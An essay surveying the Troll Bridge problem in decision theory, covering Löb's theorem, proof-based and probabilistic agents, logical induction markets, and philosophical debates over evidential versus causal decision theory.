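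For example, the extra assumption could be "PA is consistent". Under that assumption, the statement "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is trivially true. If Löb's theorem applied here, it would follow that 0 = 1. The consistency of PA would then imply a contradiction, so PA would prove itself inconsistent. Armstrong noted that the inference would be valid if "provable" meant provable with the assumption added to PA as an axiom, but the agent at the bridge searches for proofs in PA alone.

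D already contains the condition that the agent crosses. One can therefore suppose that PA proves D, then suppose that the agent crosses, derive the explosion, and drop the second supposition before using the theorem. This leaves □D → D with no extra assumption. Demski arranges the suppositions this way in a post when discussing an agent that sometimes crosses at random. Armstrong found a real gap in the written proof, but the proof's conclusion stands.

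### Changing what the agent does by default

Armstrong also suspected that the result depends too much on the last line of the agent's program. If the agent crossed whenever its searches failed, its crossing wouldn't show that it had found a proof, so nobody could infer from it that PA was inconsistent.

Demski replied first that if the agent reasons sensibly only with the right default, its designer needs a way to choose that default in advance, which Demski thought impossible. Second, the troll can be adapted to the changed agent, so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default. Demski said he hadn't checked the proof for this variant in detail. If the proof works, the agent no longer reasons as though crossing could make PA inconsistent, but it is still certain that the bridge will blow up, for what looks like a circular reason.

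Changing the last line of the program above makes no difference. PA can prove that wading yields 0, so the agent always stops by the fourth instruction, and PA can prove that too. Armstrong proposed a more general agent that also looks for proofs that an act yields −10. Demski pointed out that this agent can also always prove that wading yields 0, so it crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing is at least as good. Armstrong agreed that he had been mistaken about this agent.

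An agent that really does cross by default can be even worse off. Suppose it wades if PA proves D and crosses otherwise. If PA proves D, the agent wades, so D is true because its "if" part is false. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves D, and the agent wades. The argument doesn't depend on the troll, so this agent would refuse to cross even an ordinary bridge, for the same reason that the agent in the five-and-ten problem refuses the $10. To make it more willing to cross, a designer would need to add a chicken rule, which is the feature that the troll exploits.

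### The refusal and the certainty

The agent's refusal to cross is easy to defend, because a proof that crossing yields +10 would mean that PA proves its own consistency. Demski accepts this and objects only to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up.

The agent would refuse to cross even without that certainty. If we removed D from what the agent can prove, it would still have a proof that wading yields 0 and no proof that crossing is safe, so it would wade. The lack of a safety proof is enough to stop it, and the much stronger claim that crossing would certainly kill it needs a separate defence.

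Armstrong questioned whether the agent makes the stronger claim. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of D exists but reveals little about what the proof looks like, so he thought we couldn't tell what the agent was imagining when it considered crossing. Demski replied that he meant something simpler. The agent chooses by comparing what its acts provably imply, so those implications serve as its account of what would happen, regardless of how it proves them. Because the agent doesn't cross, D is true as a plain conditional, and so is "If the agent crosses, it gets +10." The agent uses D because it can prove only D.

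The best defence of the agent is from an observer's point of view. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it walk onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion, because the agent would never cross if PA were consistent. One commenter concluded that the agent reasons correctly about the kind of agent it is. He compared it to an agent that acts only when it is sure its logic is consistent. Such an agent would never do anything, but he blamed the lack of logical certainty rather than the agent.

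Another commenter agreed that the inference suits an observer but denied that the agent should use it to decide what to do. Demski replied that this was the problem he meant. An observer who has seen the agent cross can use the inference to explain the crossing. The agent is only considering whether to cross, yet it treats the hypothetical crossing as evidence about arithmetic and decides against crossing because that evidence would be bad news.

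The first commenter then imagined the agent insisting that it really can control whether PA is consistent, and that everything else can too. A ball could make PA inconsistent, the agent would say, by both stopping and continuing to roll. Demski thought this confused two kinds of consistency. PA proves that no statement is true together with its negation, so an agent that uses PA can be sure the ball won't do both. But PA cannot prove that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. The agent can doubt that second statement without expecting to see anything impossible happen, and the troll's program depends only on that statement.

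Demski objected that certainty of an explosion seems absurd, especially when it seems to rest only on itself, and that agents who think this way do badly. He did not find it absurd in principle that an agent could control the consistency of PA by doing what PA proves it won't do. The commenter answered the first objection by pointing out that PA can prove what the agent will think, so the agent is entitled to use that fact. The second objection has little force against this agent, which would have waded even if it had not been certain of an explosion. It would matter much more for an agent that could have crossed on good odds.

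## Why no utilities make the probabilistic agent cross

The probabilistic agent in *Troll Bridge* weighs odds instead of looking for proofs. It has a credence about each act it might perform, and it follows the first of these instructions that applies:

1. If its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses.
2. If its credence that it will stay is 0, it stays.
3. Otherwise, it performs the act with the higher expected utility conditional on performing it. If the two are equal, it stays.

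Staying means wading, which is still worth 0. The first two instructions cover the cases where a conditional expectation would be undefined. Instruction 1 is a chicken rule stated in terms of probability. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of instruction 1. If it crosses under instruction 3, the bridge holds and the agent gets +10.

The earlier proof relied on the proof-based agent crossing only if PA proves that crossing leads to a good outcome. The probabilistic agent needs only good odds to cross, so that proof doesn't directly apply, and we need a different argument to show that this agent won't cross.

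### The proof

The proof has four premises:

- Respect for logic: the agent gives credence 0 to whatever PA refutes and credence 1 to whatever PA proves.
- Self-description: PA can describe the agent and the troll, and it proves that the agent respects logic.
- Chicken rule: the agent crosses if its credence in crossing is 0.
- Conditional expectations: when both acts have positive credence, the agent compares their expected utilities conditional on performing them.

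No computer could run such an agent, because no program can decide for every statement whether PA refutes it. We can still describe the agent in PA and reason about it there.

As before, let D be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". We want to show in PA that if PA proves D, then D is true. The whole argument can be carried out in PA because of self-description. Suppose that PA proves D and that the agent crosses.

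1. D rules out a crossing that ends in anything but an explosion. The agent therefore gives such a crossing credence 0 (respect for logic).
2. Instruction 2 only ever makes the agent stay, so the agent crossed under instruction 1 or instruction 3.
3. Suppose it crossed under instruction 3. Its credence in crossing was then above 0, and all of that credence was on an explosion, so crossing had a conditional expected utility of −10 (conditional expectations).
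4. PA proves from the troll's program that wading yields 0, so staying had a conditional expected utility of 0 (respect for logic again). The agent would have stayed, which contradicts the supposition that it crossed.
5. The agent must therefore have crossed under instruction 1 (chicken rule). The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves D, then D is true. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves D. The agent respects logic, so it has credence 1 in D. If its credence in crossing is above 0, its credence in an explosion conditional on crossing is 1.

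The argument doesn't depend on how likely PA is to be inconsistent, so it applies even to an agent that is almost sure its logic is sound. Step 1 supposes that PA proves D, and an agent that respects logic must then rule out a safe crossing, however likely one seemed before.

The proof also has to cover the possibility that PA is inconsistent, since PA cannot rule this out. An inconsistent PA would prove and refute every statement. Demski notes in the comments that an agent then cannot give credence 1 to everything PA proves and credence 0 to everything PA refutes. His post defines respecting logic using only the second condition, which is enough here. If PA is inconsistent, the agent gives crossing credence 0, crosses under instruction 1 and gets blown up, as D requires.

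### From certainty to refusal

The proof shows that the agent is certain of D, but not yet that the agent stays. Suppose the agent assigned credence 0 to crossing although PA had not refuted it. None of the premises rules this out. Instruction 1 would then make the agent cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge.

To exclude this case, we must also assume that the agent gives positive credence to anything PA doesn't refute. Demski mentions this property when he compares chicken rules. The agent's credence in crossing is then 0 only if PA proves that the agent won't cross. If PA did prove this, the agent would cross, and PA could prove that from the agent's instructions. PA would then prove both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so if PA is consistent, it doesn't refute crossing. By similar reasoning, it doesn't refute staying.

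If PA is consistent, both acts have positive credence and the agent reaches instruction 3. It compares −10 for crossing with 0 for staying, and stays.

### Where the utilities enter

The proof uses the utilities only in step 4, where it compares an explosion with wading. If the explosion has a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10, it is still worse than wading, which has a utility of 0, so the agent still stays. Crossing therefore still shows that instruction 1 was responsible, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

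Raising the value of a safe crossing wouldn't make the agent cross, because the comparison doesn't include that value. Making an explosion exactly as good as wading wouldn't work either, because the agent stays when the two acts are equal.

The proof fails only if an explosion is better than wading. Suppose the river is so dangerous that wading is worth −20, while an explosion is still worth −10. An agent certain of an explosion would now cross under instruction 3, so crossing no longer shows that its credence in crossing was 0. The proof therefore can't derive an explosion from the supposition that PA proves D, and Löb's theorem can't be applied. The agent crosses because every outcome of crossing is better than wading, and the troll doesn't blow up the bridge.

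But that reverses the original ranking of the outcomes. As long as a safe crossing is better than wading and wading is better than an explosion, p in the threshold formula is 1, because the proof works separately for each set of utilities with that ranking. For the imagined agent that always refused without ever being certain, p varied with the utilities. Demski's expectation that some utilities with the original ranking should justify the risk would be reasonable if his agent had some doubt about the explosion.

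### A small doubt and a certain disaster

An agent can think its logic is very unlikely to be flawed and still be certain that crossing would end in disaster. For a numerical example, we have to specify what the agent would do if PA were inconsistent, in which case PA would refute both crossing and staying. Suppose the agent would then give credence 0 to whichever act PA refutes first, in some fixed ordering of all possible proofs, and so would take that act. The following credences are then coherent and respect logic.

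| What the agent does | Is PA consistent? | Credence | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Yes | 0.99 | 0 |
| Stays | No | 0.006 | 0 |
| Crosses | No | 0.004 | −10 |
| Crosses | Yes | 0 | PA rules this out |

The agent's credence that PA is inconsistent is 0.006 + 0.004, or 0.01. Crossing could end in disaster only if PA were inconsistent, so before the agent treats its own act as evidence, it should put the risk at no more than 0.01. At a risk of 0.01, the expected utility of crossing is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8.

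Instruction 3 uses the conditional credence instead. The agent's credence that it will cross is 0.004, all of it in the row where PA is inconsistent. Its credence in an explosion given that it crosses is therefore 0.004/0.004, or 1, and crossing has an expected utility of −10. Greater confidence in PA wouldn't change this, because the ratio would still be 1 if we divided both of the small credences by a million.

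Under Demski's own definition, an agent with an inconsistent logic gives credence 0 to everything and always crosses. The 0.006 then moves down a row, so the agent gives credence 0.01 to crossing with an inconsistent logic. The two expected utilities are still 9.8 and −10.

The last row matters most. It corresponds to the chess player's rate of sacrificing on careful days, which she could set at 0 or at 100 per cent without becoming incoherent. But the agent at the bridge must give this row zero credence if it is to respect logic, because PA refutes the statement "the agent crosses and PA is consistent".

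### What the agent cannot know about itself

The proof has an odd consequence for what the agent can know about its own credences. Once PA has proved D, it can apply steps 1 to 5 again without having to suppose that D is provable. It then proves that if the agent crosses, its credence in crossing is 0. The chicken rule gives the converse, that if its credence in crossing is 0, it crosses. The two statements are provably equivalent, so an agent that respects logic gives them the same credence:

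P(the agent crosses) = P(the agent's credence in crossing is 0)

Suppose the agent were certain that its credence in crossing was above 0. The right-hand side would then be 0, and so would the left. Its credence in crossing would therefore be 0, so it would be certain of something false, and the chicken rule would make it cross. The agent can therefore have a credence above 0 in crossing only if it is not certain that it does.

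The agent in the table has a credence of 0.004 in crossing. It must therefore give the same credence to the false claim that its credence in crossing is 0. Given its actual credences, instruction 1 doesn't apply, so the troll has no reason to strike. An observer who could read those credences would see that the bridge was safe for this agent, but the agent can't become certain that the bridge is safe for it without making that false.

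Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* that nobody knows her own credences perfectly. No one can tell by introspection whether her credence is .523924357 or .523924358. They show that this uncertainty can lead an agent that maximizes expected utility to accept a bet it is bound to lose. Their character Jane has credence 1/2 in rain but is only 50 per cent sure that this is her credence. She accepts a bet that pays her $2 if her credence in rain is something else and costs her $1 if it is 1/2. By her own credences, the bet has an expected gain of 50 cents, but she is bound to lose $1 because her credence in rain is in fact 1/2.

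The agent at the bridge can be exploited in the same way. It should be willing to pay 3 for a ticket worth 1000 if its credence in crossing is 0, because it values the ticket at 0.004 × 1000, or 4. The ticket is worthless to any agent with that credence.

Isaacs and Levinstein propose that a decision theory should evaluate acts using the agent's credences conditional on its actual decision situation, meaning the credences, utilities and options it really has, whether or not it knows them. They call such theories self-confident and describe an evidential and a causal version. The evidential version gives no answer at the bridge, because the agent would have to condition on crossing while having a positive credence in crossing, and it gives that combination credence 0. The causal version could recommend crossing, since it evaluates acts only in situations where the troll's trigger is absent.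 But an agent that cannot be sure of its own credences may not know that the theory recommends this.

### Ties and random crossings

Demski acknowledges that the details of his agent are somewhat arbitrary. He first changes the agent so that it crosses when the two acts are equally good, and changes the troll so that it blows up the bridge when there is a tie as well as when the agent's credence in crossing is 0. He reports that the proof works in the same way.

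The change to the troll is needed only when an explosion is as good as wading. If an explosion is worse, crossing and wading cannot tie in step 3, because wading is worth 0 and crossing is worth less. The original troll is then enough to make the agent refuse to cross, however the agent breaks ties.

Replacing the chicken rule with random exploration doesn't help the agent either. Demski connects the two through a series of similar rules. An agent can perform an act if it has proved that it won't, if its credence in the act is 0, or if its credence in the act is below some small ε. Or it can perform the act at random with probability ε, whatever its credences. The first two rules ensure that the agent can reason sensibly about acts it will probably not perform. The last two also give it experience of every act.

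For an agent that explores at random, Demski has the troll blow up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing in a particular round leads to −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it crosses only if it is exploring or following the chicken rule. Demski takes both cases to lead to an explosion. PA can therefore prove that if crossing provably leads to −10, then it does lead to −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

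This case is very close to the chess player's. Suppose the agent explores in 1 per cent of rounds and flips a coin in those rounds to decide whether to cross, so that it crosses at random in 0.5 per cent of all rounds. If it also crossed in every other round, only about 0.5 per cent of its crossings would end in an explosion, and crossing would have an expected utility of about 9.9. If it never crossed on purpose, all of its crossings would end in an explosion, and the expected utility would be −10. Either habit would produce credences that justify continuing it. The chess player could follow either, but because of Löb's theorem the agent can only refuse. From then on, it crosses only at random, so its experience keeps confirming that crossing is disastrous.

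The small-threshold rule leads to a similar result. If the agent refuses so reliably that its credence in crossing falls below ε, the rule makes it cross, and the troll can punish that crossing too. Over many rounds, an agent with accurate credences would cross in about a fraction ε of them and be blown up each time.

A simple reinforcement learner, which is trained on rewards and does no logical reasoning, can learn either to cross or to refuse, depending on its initial expectations. It doesn't reason about its own program, so the self-description premise fails and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. This case is not a real instance of the problem, which Demski says is about "inevitable confidence" that crossing is bad. He would not object to an agent that refused because it started out thinking PA was probably inconsistent.

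### Agents with limited time to search for proofs

A real agent cannot know everything PA proves. Demski claims the argument doesn't need this, as long as the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds the proof of D. A commenter raised a dilemma about what "PA proves D" means. If it means that a proof exists somewhere, an agent that hasn't found it may still cross because the odds look good, and step 1 fails. If it means that the agent can find a proof within its limits, step 1 works, but the agent's search can produce only finitely many theorems. Löb's theorem is about everything PA can prove, so it doesn't seem to apply to the search.

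Demski agreed that the statement should be about what the agent can find. He replied that a version of Löb's theorem can still hold for a limited search for proofs in PA, given additional assumptions. In general, a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof. For the technical details, he referred the commenter to Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

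Critch applies the result to games between programs that can write proofs about each other. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a proof, no longer than some limit, that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defect. If the limit is large enough, both find a proof and cooperate. One would expect both searches to fail, because each program's cooperation depends on the other's, and Critch reports that this outcome surprised every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question without hints.

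At the bridge, the same mechanism can make the agent worse off when it has more time to think. An agent that can search only a few short proofs may miss the proof of D, cross because the odds look good, and collect +10. If it searches long enough to find the proof, it refuses to cross. The commenter found it counterintuitive that a more limited agent could escape the troll when a perfect reasoner could not, but both outcomes follow from the premises, because a respectful agent becomes certain of D by finding a proof of it.

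### The dispute about logical induction

The most realistic of these agents uses logical induction, which treats credences as prices in a market. Programs called traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements, and a share pays out if its statement is true. A theorem prover keeps settling statements, and traders that bet badly lose money. Demski claims in his 2019 post that an agent using these prices will eventually stop crossing. It might cross for a long time, get +10 on almost every attempt and seem to have learned that the bridge is safe, then find the proof and stop. He calls this "even more frustrating" than the other cases, but leaves out his proof of the claim because it is more complicated.

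*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) sketches an agent that uses an early state of the market to choose a policy for using a later, better-informed state. A safe crossing is worth 10, staying 5 and an explosion 0, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Suppose that by the early stage the theorem prover has shown that crossing in some round leads to 0. If the market is mature enough to reflect this result properly, the best policy is to stay. An agent that crosses anyway must be exploring, so it gets 0. By Löb's theorem, crossing therefore leads to 0 in every sufficiently late round.

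Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays the refusal. As long as that stage keeps advancing from round to round, however slowly, the proof eventually appears there. Demski said he had not checked the sketch in detail.

Paul Christiano wrote in the comments that he didn't believe the argument, though he hadn't thought about it too carefully, and that one had to be very careful with Löb's theorem and the phrase "sufficiently large". He suggested a test in which a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth tries hard to make the agent cross.

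Demski answered that it depends on how the market handles proofs. In some versions, the price of a statement jumps to 100 per cent as soon as the theorem prover proves it, so a proof that crossing is bad would immediately ruin the wealthy trader. In others, the price rises quickly but not instantly. Demski would have been surprised if this made much difference, but he could see how it might block the proof, and he agreed that someone should check.

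A 2018 follow-up post, *Passing Troll Bridge*, concludes that the version with jumping prices "probably" ends up refusing to cross. The standard version also appears able to fail, because of an unexpected loophole. Its rules limit each trader's bets to what it can afford to lose, but a bet on a statement that has already been proved cannot lose, so the limit no longer applies. A small trader can wait for a proof that crossing is disastrous and then buy enough shares in that conclusion to overwhelm even a very rich trader on the other side. A proof that crossing is disastrous would therefore make the agent believe it and refuse to cross, which is the step needed to apply Löb's theorem.

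The post then closes the loophole by limiting how many shares a trader can buy at once, based on its wealth. It also adds a trader called the enforcer to keep the agent crossing. A safe crossing is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. The enforcer buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. While its money lasts, it can keep the expected utility of crossing above 0.505, slightly more than the 0.5 for staying. Traders who bet against the enforcer sell it shares for at most 51 cents. Each share pays a dollar except when the agent was exploring, so these traders lose on average. If the enforcer starts with enough money, it will very probably never run out.

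In this market, the agent doesn't have to believe that the bridge will blow up even if there is a proof that it will, because nobody can bet enough on the proof to defeat the enforcer. The agent would therefore keep crossing. Assuming that PA proves D then no longer leads to D, so Löb's theorem cannot supply the proof.

*Passing Troll Bridge* does not prove one step of this result, the claim that traders making losing bets against a much richer opponent will almost never catch up with that opponent. The result also assumes that news of successful crossings reaches the market at least as fast as news of explosions. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders with realistic computing power can exploit it, although the post claims that it keeps all the good properties proved in the original paper on logical induction. The post calls the design "horribly hacky".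 The design gets the agent to cross by weakening respect for logic, the premise that made a possible explosion certain.

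## Whether a chooser should treat its own choice as evidence

One could change the probabilistic agent's rule of rating acts by conditional expected utility instead of weakening its respect for logic. Some philosophers would object at an earlier step. They think an agent still deciding whether to cross should not have any credence about whether it will.

### Credences about one's own options

Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi later gave it the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. One argument for it treats a credence as a betting rate. Someone who would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain. According to the argument, no such rate makes sense for an act the bettor is about to choose.

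Suppose a customer in a café values tea at 5 and coffee at 4, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays a prize if she orders coffee. Without the ticket, she would order tea and get 5, but with it she can order coffee and get 4 plus the prize, minus the ticket's price. So she should buy the ticket whenever it costs less than the prize minus 1.

| Prize if she orders coffee | Most she would pay | Betting rate |
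|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

Her rate for the same act ranges from 0 to 0.9. None of these figures measures how likely she thought she was, before the offer, to order coffee, because she buys the ticket only if she means to order coffee and collect the prize.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, a critic of Spohn and Levi, read them as saying that an agent with betting rates for her own options would contradict herself. Levi replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that they make the weaker claim that unconditional probabilities for one's options play "no useful role in deliberation".

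James Joyce objected that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. The café example supports Joyce, since the ticket changes what the customer has reason to order. This interference doesn't show that she had no degree of belief about her order before the ticket was offered. If the prize is too small to affect her order, she will pay nothing for a ticket on coffee and up to the full prize for one on tea, as if she were certain of having tea. Levi could answer that she is sure of winning because the order is up to her, which is different from having evidence about it.

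*Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates that difference with a volunteer in a psychology experiment. Neuroscientists implant a chip that controls her thoughts and tell her they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime. She predicts that she will go walking, but she hasn't decided to. A decision would also give her a belief about her future, but it would be based on her reasons for walking rather than on evidence that she will walk.

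Liu and Price defend the thesis by comparing it with how people report their own beliefs. Someone who asks whether she believes it will rain usually looks at the sky instead of examining her mind. Likewise, someone who asks what she will do now usually considers what to do. Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), where he answers the betting argument and others, and suggests several uses for credences about one's options. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova replies that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. The thesis also causes a problem in game theory, where players who know that they are rational can often work out that they won't make a certain move.

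A ban on credences about one's own acts is appealing partly because it would prevent the fallacy of reasoning "I am unlikely to do this, so I shouldn't". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply that agrees this is a fallacy but considers the ban unnecessary, because an act's probability is harmless as long as it isn't used to calculate any act's expected utility. The conditional expectation at the bridge passes this test, since it depends on the ratio between two credences, not their size. The chicken rule fails the test because it makes the agent cross when its credence in crossing is 0.

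If the agent had no credence about whether it would cross, the chicken rule would never apply, and the troll that watches for it would never blow up the bridge. But this wouldn't solve the problem in general, because the proof-seeking agent has no credences at all and still concludes that crossing leads to an explosion.

The thesis also applies only to the act the agent is now choosing, so a chess player can accept it and still predict that she will blunder three moves later. If an agent may also have credences about its present act, the next question is whether they should affect its choice.

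### Acts that are symptoms

In the standard example, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose one person in ten has the lesion, and only those people get cancer, but all of them do. Nine in ten people with the lesion smoke, compared with one in ten people without it. Smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100.

A person who knows only these figures has a credence of 0.5 that she has the lesion given that she smokes, and about 0.012 given that she abstains. Under EDT, smoking is worth 10 − 50, or −40, and abstaining about −1.2, so she should abstain. Under CDT, her risk of cancer is 0.1 whatever she does, so smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −10, and she should smoke. Most people side with CDT here, because by abstaining she would give up a pleasure to avoid bad news, without doing anything to prevent the cancer.

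Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case (2007) is harder for CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live with them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people think he shouldn't press it.

Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and leaving it alone is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but 0.9 given that he presses. CDT uses 0.05, so pressing has an expected utility of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and he should press. EDT uses 0.9, so pressing has an expected utility of 1 − 90 = −89, and he should not.

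A defender of CDT can point out that Paul learns about himself while he deliberates. Brian Skyrms and Joyce have modelled how an agent's credences should change as it leans towards an act. As Paul becomes more inclined to press, he should become more confident that he is a psychopath. Once that credence passes 1/11, CDT also tells him not to press. But if he then becomes sure that he won't press, his credence falls and CDT favours pressing again. Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath, given that he doesn't press, is 0.02. CDT then rates the two acts equally when he thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that he will press. So CDT no longer firmly advises him to press, but it still doesn't give the firm advice against pressing that most people expect.

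Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, describes the dispute over such cases as an impasse, with CDT's defenders mostly suspicious of the intuitions that the examples produce. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, offers defenders another answer for unstable decisions that include a safe option. CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral, so a defender can either adopt a risk-averse version of CDT or argue that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition. Risk aversion wouldn't explain the refusal at the bridge, though, because the agent there is certain of the explosion and would refuse to cross even if the loss were only a millionth of a unit.

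### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that a smoker usually knows more than the statistics. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, she can notice the urge before she decides. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the urge.

In the smoking example, suppose everyone with the lesion feels an urge to smoke, and so does one in nine of the people without it. Nine in ten people who feel the urge smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody else does. These assumptions give the same smoking rates as before. A person who notices the urge should have a credence of 0.5 that she has the lesion, and whether she then smokes doesn't change that credence. Smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50, so she should now smoke according to EDT as well as CDT.

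*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) explains how Eells applied the same idea to Newcomb's problem. Some unknown common cause of the choice and the prediction must explain why the predictor succeeds. If that cause affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction by choosing. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

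At the bridge, the agent's motive would be whatever its program responds to. If the probabilistic agent knew that its credence in crossing was above 0, it would know that the chicken rule didn't apply and that the bridge was safe, so crossing would not be evidence of danger. The tickle defence requires this self-knowledge, but an agent that respects logic cannot have it, because certainty that its credence was above 0 would force that credence to 0.

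Self-knowledge would make matters worse for the proof-seeking agent. It would cross because it had found a proof that crossing yields +10 or that it yields 0, and PA contains such a proof only if PA is inconsistent. An agent that noticed this reason for crossing would have good evidence that the bridge was about to blow up.

Spohn also considers a case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer independently of smoking. He thinks a rational person in this case shouldn't smoke, because she shouldn't have the desire. He treats Newcomb's problem the same way, arguing that if the agent's decision causes both its act and the prediction, even a follower of CDT should decide to take one box.

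The probabilistic version of the bridge resembles this case, since the troll reacts to the agent's credences, which also determine what the agent does. By Spohn's reasoning, the agent's best state is one where it has some credence that it will cross, and crosses because it expects to do well. But PA, not the agent, determines which credences the agent may have.

Another repair would change the description of the act. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines a person who is rewarded for closing her eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them on purpose. Suppose the reward is 10, the punishment is −10, and there is a 95 per cent chance that if she closes her eyes, she does so unintentionally. Closing them then has a conditional expected utility of 9, but if she decides to close them, she gets −10. Schwarz says that both EDT and CDT go wrong here if "closing her eyes" counts as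 one of her options, because that description is not specific enough.

"Crossing" also covers both crossings that the agent chooses for their expected utility and crossings that the chicken rule forces on it. An agent that respects logic can't evaluate only the chosen kind by conditioning on it. PA proves that this agent crosses only when its credence in crossing is 0, so the agent gives a chosen crossing credence 0, and the conditional expectation is undefined.

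Some philosophers say that a deliberating agent should treat its acts as independent of everything in the past. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, notes that this would change what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. This assumption wouldn't obviously help at the bridge, because the consistency of PA is a mathematical fact, not a past event. The agent would also have to treat its acts as independent of logic, even though it can use its logic to describe its program and work out when it acts.

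### "The real smoking lesion"

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski says he has come to think of the problem as "the real smoking lesion". In both cases the agent may have an internal fault that makes it more likely to perform an act and also causes it harm. The agent concludes from this that it shouldn't perform the act, a conclusion most people find absurd. Demski prefers the bridge problem because he is generally dissatisfied with how people set up the smoking example.

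A common complaint about that example is that an agent whose lesion makes it smoke is not following the decision theory being tested, because the lesion interferes with its choice. The agent at the bridge, by contrast, runs the same program whether or not PA is consistent, and the program itself makes it cross if PA is inconsistent.

Demski also uses the comparison to explain why an agent without credences behaves as if it followed EDT. Both kinds of agent evaluate an act by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows, as they would if they had observed the act.

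However, the analogy leaves out a difference that matters for whether the refusal is absurd.

| | Smoking lesion | Psychopath Button | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible fault | A lesion | Psychopathy | Inconsistent logic |
| Act that suggests it | Smoking | Pressing | Crossing |
| Harm | Cancer | Death | Explosion |
| Does refraining prevent the harm? | No | Yes | Yes |

An agent with an inconsistent logic avoids the explosion by wading, whereas a smoker with the lesion gets cancer even if she abstains. In this respect the bridge is more like the Psychopath Button, where most people accept that what pressing the button would indicate about them is a good reason not to press it.

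But Paul has an outside reason to think that only psychopaths press the button, and it would support his refusal even if he had no settled view about the button. Crossing the bridge is a bad sign only if agents with sound logic don't cross, just as the chess player's sacrifice was a bad sign only if she rarely played it on careful days. The bridge agent's evidence comes from a proof about its own refusal, so I don't think Egan's example justifies that refusal.

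### Letting counterfactuals disagree with proofs

Eisenstat originally presented the problem as an argument for CDT. Demski writes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he was sceptical because he didn't see how anyone could say which beliefs about logical counterfactuals were correct. He uses "CDT" here for any theory that rates acts by what would happen if they were taken, whether or not it explains this by physical causes.

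He came to think he had been asking for too much. Probability theory only constrains how an agent's credences fit together, not which credences are correct. A theory of counterfactuals might likewise permit many different beliefs about what would happen and rule out only the incoherent ones.

Demski calls the most tolerant theory of this kind permissive CDT. It contains a basic expression C(A | B), which means that A would be true if B were. Its main axiom is

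C(A | B) and B together imply A

If the agent believes that crossing would yield +10, and it crosses, it must get +10 or give up the belief, so it can test such a belief by acting on it. The axiom applies only to acts the agent performs, and any further axioms must be weak enough to permit taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

This agent has no chicken rule and doesn't explore at random. It always takes the action that looks best, counting the value of what it might learn. Demski has a good reason to avoid forced exploration, because an agent that tries everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

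The permissive agent can cross the bridge. Even if PA proves D, the statement that crossing leads to −10, this agent may still believe that it would get +10 if it crossed. So one can't show in PA that the agent refuses to cross if D is provable, and the argument needs that step to apply Löb's theorem.

### The bets against CDT

Demski nevertheless rejects permissive CDT because he thinks an agent that follows it is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one at a time but that together are certain to lose it money. His argument applies to any act that has a positive probability and whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ.

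This description fits the agent that assigns probability 0.01 to having faulty logic and crossing, and 0.0025 to having sound logic and crossing. Its conditional expectation for crossing was −6 and its counterfactual expectation was 9.8. The bookmaker can exploit the difference with a ticket that has no effect if the agent wades. If the agent crosses, the ticket pays 9.8 minus the utility of the crossing, so its holder receives 19.8 after an explosion and owes 0.2 after a safe crossing.

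1. Just before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers it the ticket for 0.10. By the agent's credences, the ticket is worth 0.01 × 19.8 − 0.0025 × 0.2, or 0.1975, so the agent buys it.
2. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 0.05. The agent now considers what would happen if it crossed. It expects 9.8 from crossing, so the ticket is worth 9.8 − 9.8, or 0. If it wades, the ticket is also worth 0. Whichever act it prefers, it should sell.
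3. The agent has paid 0.10 and received 0.05, so it has lost 0.05 whatever it does at the bridge.

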